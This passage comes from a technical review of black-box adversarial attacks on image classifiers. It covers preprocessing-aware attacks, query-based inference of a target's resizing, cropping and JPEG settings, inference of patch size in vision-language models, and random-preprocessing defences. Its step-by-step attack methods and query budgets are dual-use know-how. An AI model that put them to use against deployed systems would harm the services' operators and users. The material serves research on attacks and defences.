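| Resize, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 | 91.2 | 23.8 |
| Resize, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| Quantization, 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
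| Quantization, 6 bits | 7.5 | 3.9 | 39.4 | 23.3 |
| Quantization, 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 26.1 |

Knowledge of the preprocessing helps in every case except targeted QEBA with JPEG at quality 100, where the compression had not weakened the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues summarize the pattern on their poster as "More invariance = more improvement". For untargeted attacks, knowing the quantization shortens the distance by a factor of 1.3 at 8 bits, 1.9 at 6 bits and 3.1 at 4 bits. With JPEG, the factor rises from about 1.2 at quality 100 to 6.1 at quality 60.

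The new attacks also mostly did better than SNS, which Sitawarin and colleagues adapted to the other preprocessors. The difference was small for untargeted HopSkipJump with nearest-neighbour resizing (3.7 against 3.9 for SNS). It was much larger for targeted QEBA with bilinear resizing, where SNS ended at 111.6, worse than the unaware attack. This is probably because SNS replaces QEBA's coarse noise with its own, losing QEBA's main advantage.

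The paper includes examples of altered pictures for targeted QEBA with 8-bit quantization. When the attack accounts for the rounding, the distance falls from 26.5 to 20.6 and the changes are noticeably harder to see, but a close look still reveals traces of the target-category picture from which the attack started.

### How much of the lost strength returns

The claim of full recovery holds for the crop and for nearest-neighbour resizing. Their untargeted distances are 3.6 and 3.7, compared with 3.6 for the network without preprocessing, and their targeted distances are within 3% of that network's. Photograph size also has little effect on the aware attack. For nearest-neighbour resizing from 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels per side, its untargeted distances were 3.4, 3.6 and 3.7, while the unaware attack's distance grew with photograph size.

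Bilinear resizing makes the attack harder even for an attacker who knows about it. The distances for preprocessing-aware attacks are 1.7 times the bare-network distance for untargeted HopSkipJump and 1.6 times for targeted QEBA. As in the two-pixel case, averaging means that the attacker must change the original image more to produce the same change in the resized image.

If the attack changes all positions by similar amounts, the pseudo-inverse formula predicts that bilinear resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side multiplies the distance by about 1.57. The targeted attack's distance on the bare network is 19.1, so the predicted distance with resizing is 30.0, which matches the measured distance. For the untargeted attack, the predicted distance is 5.7 and the measured distance is 6.0.

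The Bypassing Attack removes nearly all of the avoidable extra distance here, and what remains comes from the averaging itself. Both the averaging and the image size increase the distance for a HopSkipJump attack that is unaware of the resizing. Knowledge of the resizing shortened that distance by a factor of between 4.2 and 4.6 for all three interpolation methods, close to the 4.57 ratio of the photograph's side to the network input's side.

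As the rounding in quantization or JPEG gets coarser, the aware untargeted attack does better than the attack on the bare network, ending at a distance of 3.1 for 4-bit quantization and 1.5 for JPEG at quality 60. The experiments don't isolate the reason. The aware targeted attack does worse as the rounding gets coarser. With 4-bit quantization, it ends at 28.8, about 50% farther than the 19.1 for the bare network.

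It is unclear how much JPEG at quality 60 weakens the targeted preprocessing-aware attack. The main comparison of compression settings gives a distance of 26.1, 37% above the distance for the bare network, but the results for individual attack settings include a distance of 21.0, only 10% above it. The unaware attack's distance is 52.7 in both places, so the aware attack is clearly better, by a factor of 2.0 or 2.5.

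### When bypassing makes the attack worse

In the detailed results of Sitawarin and colleagues, the Bypassing Attack sometimes did worse than the unaware attack at the smallest image size, although they write that it is preferable at every size they tried. With bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels per side, untargeted HopSkipJump ended at 6.1 with the Bypassing Attack and 5.1 without it, and Sign-OPT ended at 9.9 with it and 7.8 without it.

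The Bypassing Attack minimizes the change to the small image, which doesn't always minimize the change to the photograph. This matters most when the system shrinks the photograph only slightly, because neighbouring pixels in the small image then depend on some of the same original pixels. Suppose the first pixel in the small image is the average of original pixels 1 and 2, and the second is the average of original pixels 2 and 3. The smallest change to the original pixels that raises both averages by 0.2 is (0.133, 0.267, 0.133), with a norm of 0.327. The smallest change that raises the first average and lowers the second by 0.2 is (0.4, 0, −0.4), with a norm of 0.566. The two changes are the same size in the small image, but the second is 73% larger in the photograph.

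HopSkipJump's independent noise contains many such opposite changes to neighbouring pixels, while QEBA's coarse noise contains few. This would explain why targeted QEBA did slightly better with the Bypassing Attack even at this size (21.5 instead of 21.9). When an image shrinks to less than half its side length, bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from its own set of old pixels, so the problem disappears.

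The Biased-Gradient Attack avoids this problem because it works with the distance in the original space. It reduced the untargeted HopSkipJump distance to 3.4 in the same setting. For larger photographs, neither method is always better. With bilinear resizing from 1,024 pixels, the Biased-Gradient Attack was slightly better for untargeted HopSkipJump (5.6 against 6.0) but worse for targeted QEBA (36.4 against 30.0).

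### Knowledge compared with a better algorithm

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessor right matters more than using a stronger attack, and that even their least efficient aware attack beats all unaware ones. This is true for large photographs. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 pixels, the weakest aware untargeted attack was Sign-OPT at 5.8, and the strongest unaware one was HopSkipJump at 16.5. For targeted attacks, the corresponding figures were 46.3 and 90.5.

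With the crop, the choice of algorithm matters more than knowing about the preprocessing. Aware Sign-OPT again ended at 5.8, but unaware HopSkipJump reached 4.2. In targeted attacks, aware Sign-OPT ended at 46.0 and unaware QEBA at 22.2. The crop wastes only about an eighth of the distance, so an attacker can't gain much by knowing about it.

Knowing the preprocessing can also fail to help an attack if its settings are wrong. For JPEG at quality 100, untargeted HopSkipJump with default settings ended at 5.7 without knowledge of the compression and at 28.9 with the Biased-Gradient Attack, which uses that knowledge. At 4 bits, the aware attack with default settings ended at 19.2, about twice the tuned unaware attack's 9.7.

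The best settings also differ between the two versions. For 4-bit quantization, the unaware attack did best with a step setting of 100,000, while the aware attack did best with 1,000. The aware attack ended at 42.6 when the setting was 100,000. Someone who tuned the unaware attack and then added knowledge of the preprocessing without changing the settings would therefore make the attack more than four times worse.

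### Several steps together

If a chain consists only of crops and resizing, the attacker can bypass all the steps together. But Sitawarin and colleagues can't bypass the 8-bit rounding that happens in an ordinary upload, so when a chain includes this rounding, they treat the whole chain as one preprocessor and run the Biased-Gradient Attack on it.

Knowledge of the preprocessing helped much less when the steps were combined than the results for separate steps would suggest. The system resized a photograph of 1,024 pixels per side to 256, cropped it to 224 and rounded it to 8 bits. Targeted QEBA ended at 97.9 with knowledge of these steps and 122.4 without it, an improvement of 20%. The attack on the bare network ended at 19.1.

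Image size could explain part of this gap. If each attack spread its change evenly, the typical change per value would be 12.6 steps out of 255 for the bare network, 14.1 for the aware attack and 17.6 for the unaware one. By this measure, the aware attack's noise in the final photograph would be only about 12% stronger than the noise needed against the bare network.

In total distance, the measure that Sitawarin and colleagues use, the aware attack remains five times worse. Image size doesn't explain this, because an attacker who knows how the system resizes a photograph should be able to leave most of its pixels unchanged. With resizing from 1,024 pixels as the only preprocessing step, the Biased-Gradient Attack ended at a distance of 19.6 with nearest-neighbour interpolation, 28.1 with bicubic and 36.4 with bilinear. The 8-bit rounding alone increased the bare-network distance by 8%. Increasing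 the bilinear distance, the largest of the three, by the same proportion gives about 39, well under half of 97.9.

One possible cause is that resizing to 256 and then cropping to 224 isn't idempotent. If an attacker submits probes that are already preprocessed, the system enlarges and crops them again, so the labels it returns don't correspond to the changes the attacker recorded. Adding a margin around each probe would prevent this. The published distances don't show whether repeated preprocessing was the problem.

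An attacker could also handle the preprocessing steps separately. They would bypass the resizing and the crop by submitting 256 by 256 images with a margin, and use the Biased-Gradient Attack only for the rounding. They would then recover the full-size photograph with the pseudo-inverse. Based on the separate results, the distance might be about 21 to 32, depending on the interpolation method, though rounding the recovered photograph could increase it.

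### Learned preprocessors and other networks

Some systems compress or clean up images with a neural network. These networks generally aren't idempotent, since a second pass changes the image again. Sitawarin and colleagues used them partly to test whether the Biased-Gradient Attack works when its assumption of idempotence fails.

Knowledge of the preprocessing still helped against one neural compression model. The slides by Sitawarin and colleagues report an untargeted distance of 12.6, which is smaller than the unaware attack's distance by a factor of 2.7 or about 2.0, depending on which of the two published unaware distances is right. Even allowing for the slightly larger images in this test, 12.6 is far above the distance for ResNet-18 without preprocessing.

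The Biased-Gradient Attack also outperformed both the unaware attack and SNS on SwinIR, a network that removes noise from images. Calculating gradients through SwinIR took so much memory that the researchers had to reduce the images to 128 by 128 pixels. For the learned preprocessors, they also cut the search for λ in the recovery phase from ten steps to three. Using knowledge of such a preprocessor therefore takes more resources, mostly computation rather than queries.

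For targeted QEBA, the Biased-Gradient Attack also beat SNS on the study's other two classifiers, the convolutional network EfficientNetV2-Tiny and the vision transformer DeiT3-Small.

| Classifier and preprocessing | Unaware | SNS | Biased-Gradient Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-Tiny, nearest-neighbour resize from 1,024 to 288 | 134.2 | 117.7 | 32.3 |
| DeiT3-Small, JPEG quality 60 | 95.9 | 76.6 | 48.1 |

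The advantage of knowing the preprocessing therefore isn't specific to ResNet-18. The results don't include distances for the same two classifiers without preprocessing, so they don't show whether the attack works as well as it would without preprocessing.

### Later work with unknown or mismatched preprocessing

*From Attack to Defense* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about compression. It tested HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack against JPEG compression, a median filter and a reduction in the number of pixel levels, and found that even mild preprocessing settings made most attacks ineffective. In one example, HopSkipJump made a ResNet-152 classify an airship as a sea cucumber, and either JPEG compression or the median filter restored the correct label with nearly 100% confidence.

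This is compatible with the results of Sitawarin and colleagues if the attacks in the 2024 tests didn't account for the filters, as seems to be the case.

Other work deals with attackers who can't query the target while building the image and may not know its preprocessing. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that researchers often fed adversarial examples straight into the target network or only resized them first. Restoring each network's normal preprocessing weakened the attacks. The paper recommends resizing images to the substitute model's normal input size without cropping them, since the attacker can't know the target's pipeline in this setting.

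An attacker can also make the adversarial change survive many possible preprocessors by averaging the gradient over a range of crops, sizes or other transformations, a method called expectation over transformation. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) applies a similar idea to privacy, adding changes to people's photographs meant to spoil the training of face-recognition systems. It calculates these changes through a differentiable crop and resize, much as the Biased-Gradient Attack uses a differentiable approximation of t. But the person protecting the photographs doesn't know what image size, interpolation method or JPEG quality someone else will use later, so the changes have to work for a range of resizing operations.

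*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) added transformations that imitate preprocessing to several attacks on face recognition, to protect them against uncertainty about the target's preprocessing. The attacks then transferred better to systems that used other face detectors to locate and crop the face. They became slightly weaker when the attacker's preprocessing already matched the target's, but not enough to reduce the success rate.

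*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) criticizes a comparison of seven face detectors, apparently the same study, for cropping the detected faces without aligning them. Alignment moves and rotates each face so that features such as the eyes are in standard positions, which the paper argues removes much of the variation between detectors. An attacker who prepares for every detector's crop could therefore be guarding against differences that largely disappear before the image reaches the recognition network.

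## How an attacker can infer unknown preprocessing

To use the Bypassing Attack or the Biased-Gradient Attack, an attacker needs to know the preprocessor t, which users of a service usually can't see. Some services publish their resizing settings. *Decamouflage* and the 2023 work by Quiring and colleagues note that an attacker can infer unpublished settings from queries. Xiao and colleagues had already fooled several commercial services without being told how those services scaled images.

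Sitawarin and colleagues developed a more general procedure that needs only hard labels and also covers cropping and JPEG compression. The attacker lists possible preprocessors, such as bilinear resizing to 224 by 224 pixels, and tests them one at a time. To test a guess, the attacker alters an image in ways that the guessed preprocessor would erase, then checks whether the label changes.

Identifying the preprocessing from a list of candidates is much easier than copying a whole network. Earlier methods needed between a thousand and ten million queries to copy a network with only about a thousand parameters. They also relied on high-precision inputs and outputs, but an ordinary user can submit only 8-bit files and gets back one label.

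### Building an unstable pair

Most images are too far from the decision boundary for this test, because a small change leaves their labels the same whether or not the preprocessor erases it. The attacker therefore builds an unstable pair, meaning two images that differ by 1/255 in a single pixel value but get different labels.

The attacker starts with any two images that have different labels and runs two binary searches:

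1. Make a mixture by taking each pixel at random from one image or the other, and query it. The mixture replaces the image that has the same label. The two images now differ in about half as many places as before. Repeat until they differ in one pixel value.
2. Set that value halfway between the two versions and query the result, which again replaces the image with the same label. Repeat until the values differ by a single 8-bit level, 1/255.

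With many categories, a mixture may get a third label. It can then replace either image, since the two labels will still differ.

For a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, perfect halving would take about 30 queries. Sitawarin and colleagues put the number at about 40, depending on the image size. Neither search requires knowledge of the preprocessing. Both also avoid pixels that the system crops away or ignores, because the last remaining difference must reach the classifier to change the label.

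The two finished images, u₀ and u₁, lie very close together on opposite sides of the decision boundary. If the same random change to both images reaches the classifier, it usually moves them much further than the gap between them. Both then end up on the same side, and one label changes.

### Testing a guess with pre-images

Suppose t* is the real preprocessor and t̃ is the attacker's guess. The attacker looks for pre-images u₀′ ≠ u₀ and u₁′ ≠ u₁ such that t̃(u₀′) = t̃(u₀) and t̃(u₁′) = t̃(u₁).

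Sitawarin and colleagues use trial and error to find different images that t̃, the attacker's guess at the preprocessing, maps to the same output. The attacker raises or lowers a random pixel value by 1/255, applies t̃, and keeps the change if the output stays the same. After many such changes, the image can differ a lot from the original. The attacker does all this on their own computer, without querying the classifier.

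Suppose a system shrinks a row of four pixels to two by keeping pixels 1 and 3. The classifier returns "cat" if their values add up to at least 200, and "dog" otherwise. The rows (100, 50, 99, 70) and (100, 50, 100, 70) are an unstable pair, with sums of 199 and 200. The attacker tests two guesses:

| Guess | Change to both rows | Sums | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pixels 1 and 3 (correct) | Pixel 2 up 40, pixel 4 down 50 | 199, 200 | dog, cat |
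| Keeps pixels 2 and 4 (wrong) | Pixel 1 up 3, pixel 3 up 2 | 204, 205 | cat, cat |
| Keeps pixels 2 and 4 (wrong) | Pixel 1 down 3, pixel 3 up 1 | 197, 198 | dog, dog |
| Keeps pixels 2 and 4 (wrong) | Pixel 1 up 2, pixel 3 down 2 | 199, 200 | dog, cat |

A correct guess always passes. If t̃ = t*, then for either image

f(t*(u′)) = f(t̃(u′)) = f(t̃(u)) = f(t*(u)),

so the label can't change. A wrong guess usually fails because some of the changes reach the classifier, but these changes may cancel out, as in the last row of the table.

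The example also shows why the attacker needs two images. An upward shift changes only the "dog" label and a downward shift changes only the "cat" label, so an attacker with one image would miss about half of the wrong guesses.

On their poster, Sitawarin and colleagues describe a simpler version in which the attacker submits t̃(u) itself. This works if the preprocessor is idempotent, because t̃(u) is then a pre-image of u. The general method doesn't require idempotence, so it can also test non-idempotent recipes such as resizing followed by cropping.

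The attacker's guess must match the real software's arithmetic very closely. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that have different correct answers but look identical to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text. When they calculated the difference between the images with real numbers and rounded it to whole pixel values, none of 72 attempts gave an exact match, and about 1% of the values still differed after resizing. On an unstable pair, errors this small could change a label and make the attacker reject a correct guess.

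Cakiroglu and colleagues made exact matches possible by using the whole-number arithmetic of the resizing software. Their method worked for 17 of 20 preprocessing configurations, and they proved that it couldn't work for the other three. Pre-images may still exist for those three, because the method requires the difference to vanish before the software rounds its results, whereas the trial-and-error search also accepts changes that disappear in the rounding.

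Area scaling, which resists attacks that hide one picture inside another, can also turn two different images into exactly the same output. If a system averages four pixels equally, raising one by a level and lowering another by a level leaves the average unchanged. A resizing method that protects against scaling attacks can therefore still be easy to identify.

### How many trials a guess needs

A wrong guess can pass by luck, so the attacker may test each guess with several pairs of pre-images. Sitawarin and colleagues accept a guess when a wrong one would have had at most a 0.01 chance of passing.

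If each trial independently exposes a wrong guess with probability 0.6, a wrong guess passes five trials with probability 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.0102, just above the threshold. A sixth trial reduces this to 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004. Each trial takes two queries, one for each image, so accepting a guess takes 12 queries. Rejecting a guess usually takes fewer, because the attacker can stop at the first changed label.

Larger changes to the pre-images make each trial more likely to expose a wrong guess about the preprocessing. Trials that reuse one unstable pair may not be fully independent, so the attacker can build more pairs to be more confident in the result.

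The 0.01 threshold applies to each guess separately, so false passes become more likely as the list grows. If an attacker tests 600 wrong guesses before the right one, and each has a 0.01 chance of passing, about six will pass. The published procedure returns the first guess that passes, so it would probably return a wrong one. Running twelve trials per guess, each with a 0.6 chance of exposing a wrong guess, would reduce the chance of any false pass among the 600 to about 1%. For a dozen or so guesses, the original threshold is adequate.

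### Query counts on Hugging Face

Sitawarin and colleagues tested the method on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a platform that stores trained models and runs them through an API. Most of these models come with a published description of their preprocessing, which the researchers used to check their results. For each experiment they picked ten ImageNet models at random.

| What the attacker has to find | Queries, mean ± standard deviation |
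|---|---|
| Any resize to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |
| Any centre crop | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |
| A typical resize | 48.7 ± 6.8 |

The typical resizes are those that at least two models use. They cover seven sizes (224, 248, 256, 288, 299, 384 and 512 pixels), each with bilinear or bicubic interpolation, which gives 14 guesses. The full range from 200 to 800 pixels gives 1,202 guesses with the same two methods. An exhaustive search can reach the right guess early or late, which helps explain the large spread in the first row.

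An attacker can find the size of a crop with a binary search. Suppose the system crops a 256-pixel image to 224. If the attacker guesses 240, the pre-images change only the outermost 8 pixels on each side, so the guess passes even though it's wrong, because the system discards all of those pixels. If the attacker guesses 200, the changes extend into the part that the classifier receives, and a label will probably change. The correct size is therefore the smallest one that passes, and the search finds it in about eight guesses.

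If the totals include the 40 or so queries for the unstable pair, a typical resize would leave only about nine for testing guesses, fewer than the 12 needed to accept one guess in the example above. This suggests that a single trial usually exposed a wrong guess on these models, and that 0.6 is pessimistic. However, the table gives only query counts, not how often the method identified the wrong preprocessor.

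Inferring the preprocessing takes few queries compared with the attack that follows. Finding an arbitrary resize takes 632 queries, about 13% of the 5,000 allowed for one image, and finding a typical resize takes about 1%. According to their slides, the attacker has to do this only once per system. Over 1,000 images, 632 queries average less than one per image.

Identifying the resize can be worthwhile even for attacking a single image, because the QEBA attack that ignored the resize remained less effective than the version that accounted for it, even after 50,000 queries.

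### Missing guesses and software differences

The attacker can identify a preprocessor only if it is on the list of candidates. The results for typical and arbitrary resizing show how the number of queries grows with the length of the list, but in both cases the list was meant to include the correct preprocessor. If it doesn't, the procedure should reject every guess, unless a wrong one passes by chance.

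Some real systems use input sizes that are missing from one or both of the lists above. *Decamouflage* gives the input size of AlexNet, an older image classifier, as 227 by 227 pixels, which is in the full range but not among the typical sizes. Neither list includes the input sizes of LeNet-5, a small early network (32 by 32 pixels), or the self-driving network DAVE-2 (200 by 66).

Knowing the size and interpolation method may not be enough to identify the operation, since Pillow's bilinear method differs from OpenCV's. Trail of Bits used test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges to identify the software behind production AI systems. Each resizing method leaves its own traces in these patterns, such as blurring or false colours. An attacker who gets only a category name can't see these traces directly and has to include each library's implementation among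 the guesses.

This would lengthen the search but probably not defeat it. The eleven resizing methods in *SysNoise* and every size from 200 to 800 pixels give 6,611 possible combinations. At one or two queries per guess, an attacker would need roughly 3,300 to 6,600 queries on average, about as many as it takes to attack one image. With only the seven typical sizes, there would be 77 combinations, and the total would be around 80 to 120 queries. These query counts are extrapolated from the Hugging Face results, and nobody appears to have measured them.

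### Several steps in a row

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that an attacker can identify a chain of preprocessors one step at a time. The attacker first treats everything after the initial step as part of the classifier. After identifying that step, the attacker uses it to build pre-images that test the next one. Sitawarin and colleagues give no query counts for this process.

If the published query counts add up, inferring both a resize and a crop would take fewer than 700 queries. Testing every combination would take far more, since 1,202 resizes and 250 crop sizes make about 300,000 pairs.

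According to Sitawarin and colleagues, the order of resizing and cropping hardly matters, because either order can give nearly the same result with different settings. For example, shrinking a photograph from 1,024 pixels per side to 256 and then cropping it to 224 is equivalent to cropping it to 896 and then shrinking it to 224.

But even a small difference between the two orders may matter for an unstable pair. If the photograph has 1,000 pixels per side, the equivalent crop is 875 pixels wide, which leaves a margin of 62.5 pixels on each side. The crop can't split a pixel, so the two orders give slightly different images, and the attacker might reject a guess that is right for practical purposes. Testing common recipes as a whole, in their usual order, would avoid this problem.

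Outside researchers may have had difficulty checking such cases. Sitawarin and colleagues' code page, which its owner archived in May 2024, contained only the words "Coming soon!" in its section on preprocessor extraction.

### Inferring the settings of vision-language models

In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to vision-language models, which return text. They inferred the image size these models use internally and the size of the square patches into which the models divide an image.

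Researchers showed a model a grid of coloured squares, typically six by six, and asked how many squares it had per side. When the edges of the squares coincide with the edges of the patches the model divides the image into, each patch contains a single colour and the model loses most of the visual cues for counting. Its accuracy therefore drops at regular intervals as the squares get larger. If the system keeps the image at its original scale, the interval equals the patch size.

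If the system resizes every image to a fixed size S, the attacker places the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas with side L. For patches of size P, the drops then occur at intervals of

T = P·L/S.

Suppose a model resizes a 672-pixel canvas to an internal size of 336 pixels and divides it into 14-pixel patches. The patch boundaries are then 28 pixels apart on the canvas. The attacker can divide the canvas size by this interval to get 24, which is the ratio of internal size to patch size. An internal size of 384 with 16-pixel patches gives the same ratio, so the attacker can't distinguish the two configurations from the ratio alone.

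To choose between 336 and 384 pixels, the attacker resizes the same test images to each size and compares the model's predictions with those for the originals. The predictions should match more often at the correct size, because the system doesn't have to resize those images again. This resembles the test on the poster by Sitawarin and colleagues, but the attacker counts matches over many images instead of relying on a guarantee. If only the 336-pixel version matches for 30 images and only the 384-pixel version for 8, the test statistic is (30 − 8)/√38 ≈ 3.6, above the required 3.1.

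Hu and colleagues report reliably recovering these settings for open Qwen-VL models and proprietary models, including GPT and Claude. The method assumes that the system doesn't crop the image. An attacker can check this by placing marks or short words near the edges and asking the model whether they are visible.

The attack seems to need many more queries than guess-and-check. Hu and colleagues used 200 images for each square size and repeated the experiment six times. Without the repetitions, testing 50 square sizes would still take 10,000 queries. The repetitions were useful because some of the commercial models gave different answers to the same question even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

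### Systems that give inconsistent labels

Guess-and-check has no such protection against a classifier that gives the same image different labels. The proof that a correct guess always passes assumes consistent labels, and the Hugging Face experiments covered only resizing, cropping and JPEG compression, which are normally deterministic.

If the system adds random noise or resizes each image by a random amount, the label of an image near the boundary can change between identical queries, which may mislead the binary searches. Even if the attacker obtains a pair, each image could get either label about half the time. The probability that all 12 labels stay the same in six trials would then be only 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, even if the attacker's guess is correct.

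An attacker could detect the problem by submitting u₀ several times. They could then compare how often each label appears for an image and for its pre-image. A correct guess should leave these frequencies unchanged. This would require many queries for every guess, and Sitawarin and colleagues did not test it.

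## Preprocessing used as a defence

Random resizing can mislead an attacker who is trying to infer the preprocessing, and developers can also use it to disrupt the attack itself. Researchers have proposed many preprocessing steps for this purpose. Some are fixed, such as JPEG compression at a set quality, and others change randomly with every query.

### Fixed transformations

*FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) puts smoothing filters, which replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, in front of a network that recognizes German traffic signs. Three white-box attacks made the network classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit when the altered picture went straight into it, but not when it was filtered first. Averaging over more than 32 neighbouring pixels lowered the network's accuracy by removing details it needed. The three attacks made little or no allowance for the filter.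 The paper also presents an attack that takes the filter into account, and reports that it still fools the network.

In the same year, Guo and colleagues proposed defences including compression, lower bit depth (a form of quantization), and random cropping and resizing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner soon showed that such defences fail against white-box attackers who know about them. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes the gradient of a smooth approximation, much as the Biased-Gradient Attack does. For random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

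*DRIFT* (2025) used both techniques on newer networks, with changes of at most 4/255 per value. JPEG compression and BaRT, a defence that applies random transformations, each left two of the networks with less than 10% accuracy. The paper's own defence kept accuracy above 50%.

Fixed transformations also do little against an attacker who queries the system through them. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the score-based Square Attack. Robust accuracy, the share of images still labelled correctly under attack, was 36.1% without preprocessing. It fell to 31.7% when the system rotated every image by a fixed 5 degrees, and to 26.6% at a fixed 10 degrees. When the system chose a new random angle of up to 10 degrees each time, robust accuracy was 49.8%. The fixed angles may have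 done worse partly because the network recognizes tilted images less well.

### Why averaging costs more without full access

A white-box attacker averages gradients over random draws of the preprocessing on their own computer. Thirty draws take thirty gradient calculations, and the defender sees none of them. An attacker who sees only hard labels has to query the classifier for every draw and gets one label each time.

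A random defence can therefore fail completely in a white-box test and still make a label-only attack need more queries than its budget allows. The white-box result means that adversarial examples still exist close to the original image, but it doesn't measure how many queries a label-only attacker needs to find one.

### What noisy labels do to a search

Binary search relies on every answer being accurate. Suppose the boundary lies 30% of the way from the original image to a mislabelled one. The first query, at the midpoint, should return a wrong label. If randomness makes the system return the correct label, the attacker discards the half of the line that contains the boundary. Even if all later answers are accurate, the search ends at the midpoint, two thirds farther from the original than the boundary is. If the system instead returns a wrong label for a point short of the boundary, the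 attacker is left with an image that the system usually labels correctly.

The attacker can repeat each query and take a majority vote. Suppose noise flips 30% of the answers near the boundary. A vote of 15 queries is wrong if at least 8 answers are false, which happens about 5% of the time. A search that takes 10 queries on a consistent system now takes 150, and all ten votes are right with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. With 39 queries per step, the probability of success rises to about 0.96, but the search requires 390 queries. Real searches are somewhat easier because the early steps often test points far from the boundary, where the labels are steady.

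Gradient estimates tolerate false answers better, since no single answer decides the result. In HopSkipJump's average, a false answer adds the probe's direction with the wrong sign. If a share ε of the answers is false, the useful part of the average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. According to a formula in *PopSkipJump*, the attacker then needs

1/(1 − 2ε)²

times as many probes for an equally accurate estimate. With 30% false answers, that is 6.25 times as many. Voting would be wasteful here. A vote of 15 on every probe would reduce the error rate to 5%, but the estimate would take about 18 times as many queries as it does without noise. The attacker does better to spend the queries on new directions.

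When the system adds random noise to the pixels, the share of wrong answers depends on the size of the attacker's probes. If the noise changes a typical pixel value by ν, a probe changes it by μ, and the decision boundary is flat at this scale, the attacker needs 1 + (ν/μ)² times as many probes as without noise. At a distance of 20, HopSkipJump's default probes are so faint that noise of 0.01 would multiply the number needed by roughly a billion.

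With probes as strong as the noise, an attack would need only twice as many. But on a 224 by 224 image, such a probe is about as large as the final perturbation of a good untargeted attack. The boundary may curve noticeably over that distance, making the estimate less accurate.

Random crops, resizes and rotations disrupt the attacker's probes by moving the picture slightly on each query, so the same pattern reaches different inputs of the network each time. This probably disrupts probes made of independent noise for each pixel the most, since a coarse pattern hardly changes when it shifts by a pixel or two.

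### Random noise against score-based attacks

Most tests of random preprocessing let the attacker see the classifier's scores. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and reported that even small noise neutralized most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, considered this too optimistic because attackers can use larger probes. When the noise and the probes were both 0.01, the score-based attack NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. In their theory, too, the defence's effect is determined by the ratio of noise size to probe size, ν/μ. However, the theory gives an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs, so it doesn't prove that attacks must be slow.

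Larger probes have a cost of their own. On ImageNet, increasing them from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

An attacker can also average the scores from repeated queries. Qin and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a fixed total of 10,000 queries per image. Using ten queries for each score reduced the Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%, but NES's rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because NES had fewer steps left. They conclude that averaging has a limited effect, although it removed about half of the protection against the Square Attack.

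After tuning the attacks in these ways, Qin and colleagues measured the effect of noise of 0.02 on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The Square Attack's failure rate rose from 0% to 10.1%, while the failure rate of Bandit, another score-based attack, rose from 2% to 53.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74.9% to 73.0%. A defender who judged the noise by its effect on Bandit would greatly overestimate its protection against the Square Attack.

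Fine-tuning the network on noisy images allowed the researchers to increase the noise to 0.05. The Square Attack then failed on 14.6% of images, and clean accuracy fell to 71.2%.

More recent results are similar. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, used noise of 0.01 and allowed only 1,000 queries. On a ResNet-50, the noise reduced the Square Attack's success rate under an ℓ∞ limit from 99.5% to 83.5%, and Bandit's from 87.1% to 45.6%, while lowering clean accuracy by 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by 1%, and one attack that changes only a few pixels succeeded slightly more often with the noise (82.9%) than without it (79.8%).

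### Random crops and rotations

Ali and colleagues compared noise with two other random preprocessing steps. One crops the image, keeping at least 80%, and enlarges it again. The other rotates it by up to 10 degrees. They added each one to networks that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples. The Square Attack could change each value by up to 0.05 and used 100,000 queries per image, ten for each of the attack's 10,000 steps.

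| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.7% | 32.2% | 61.6% | 9.8% |
| With random noise | 87.8% | 53.5% | 56.7% | 18.1% |
| With random crop and resize | 88.1% | 53.5% | 59.9% | 27.5% |
| With random rotation | 88.7% | 54.4% | 59.1% | 25.6% |

Random noise, cropping and rotation did about equally well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, cropping and rotation protected more images than noise and reduced clean accuracy less. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy the most. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 74.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, 13 points more than the adversarially trained version. The attack still brought ImageNet accuracy below 28% with every defence in the table.

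These figures also depend on a vote over ten random versions of each image. The defended system classifies every version and returns the most common label, which keeps clean accuracy high. In the tests, however, the attacker received the scores for only one version per query and needed ten queries to average over ten. A real service would return the result of the vote, so a single query would give the attacker much of the benefit of averaging.

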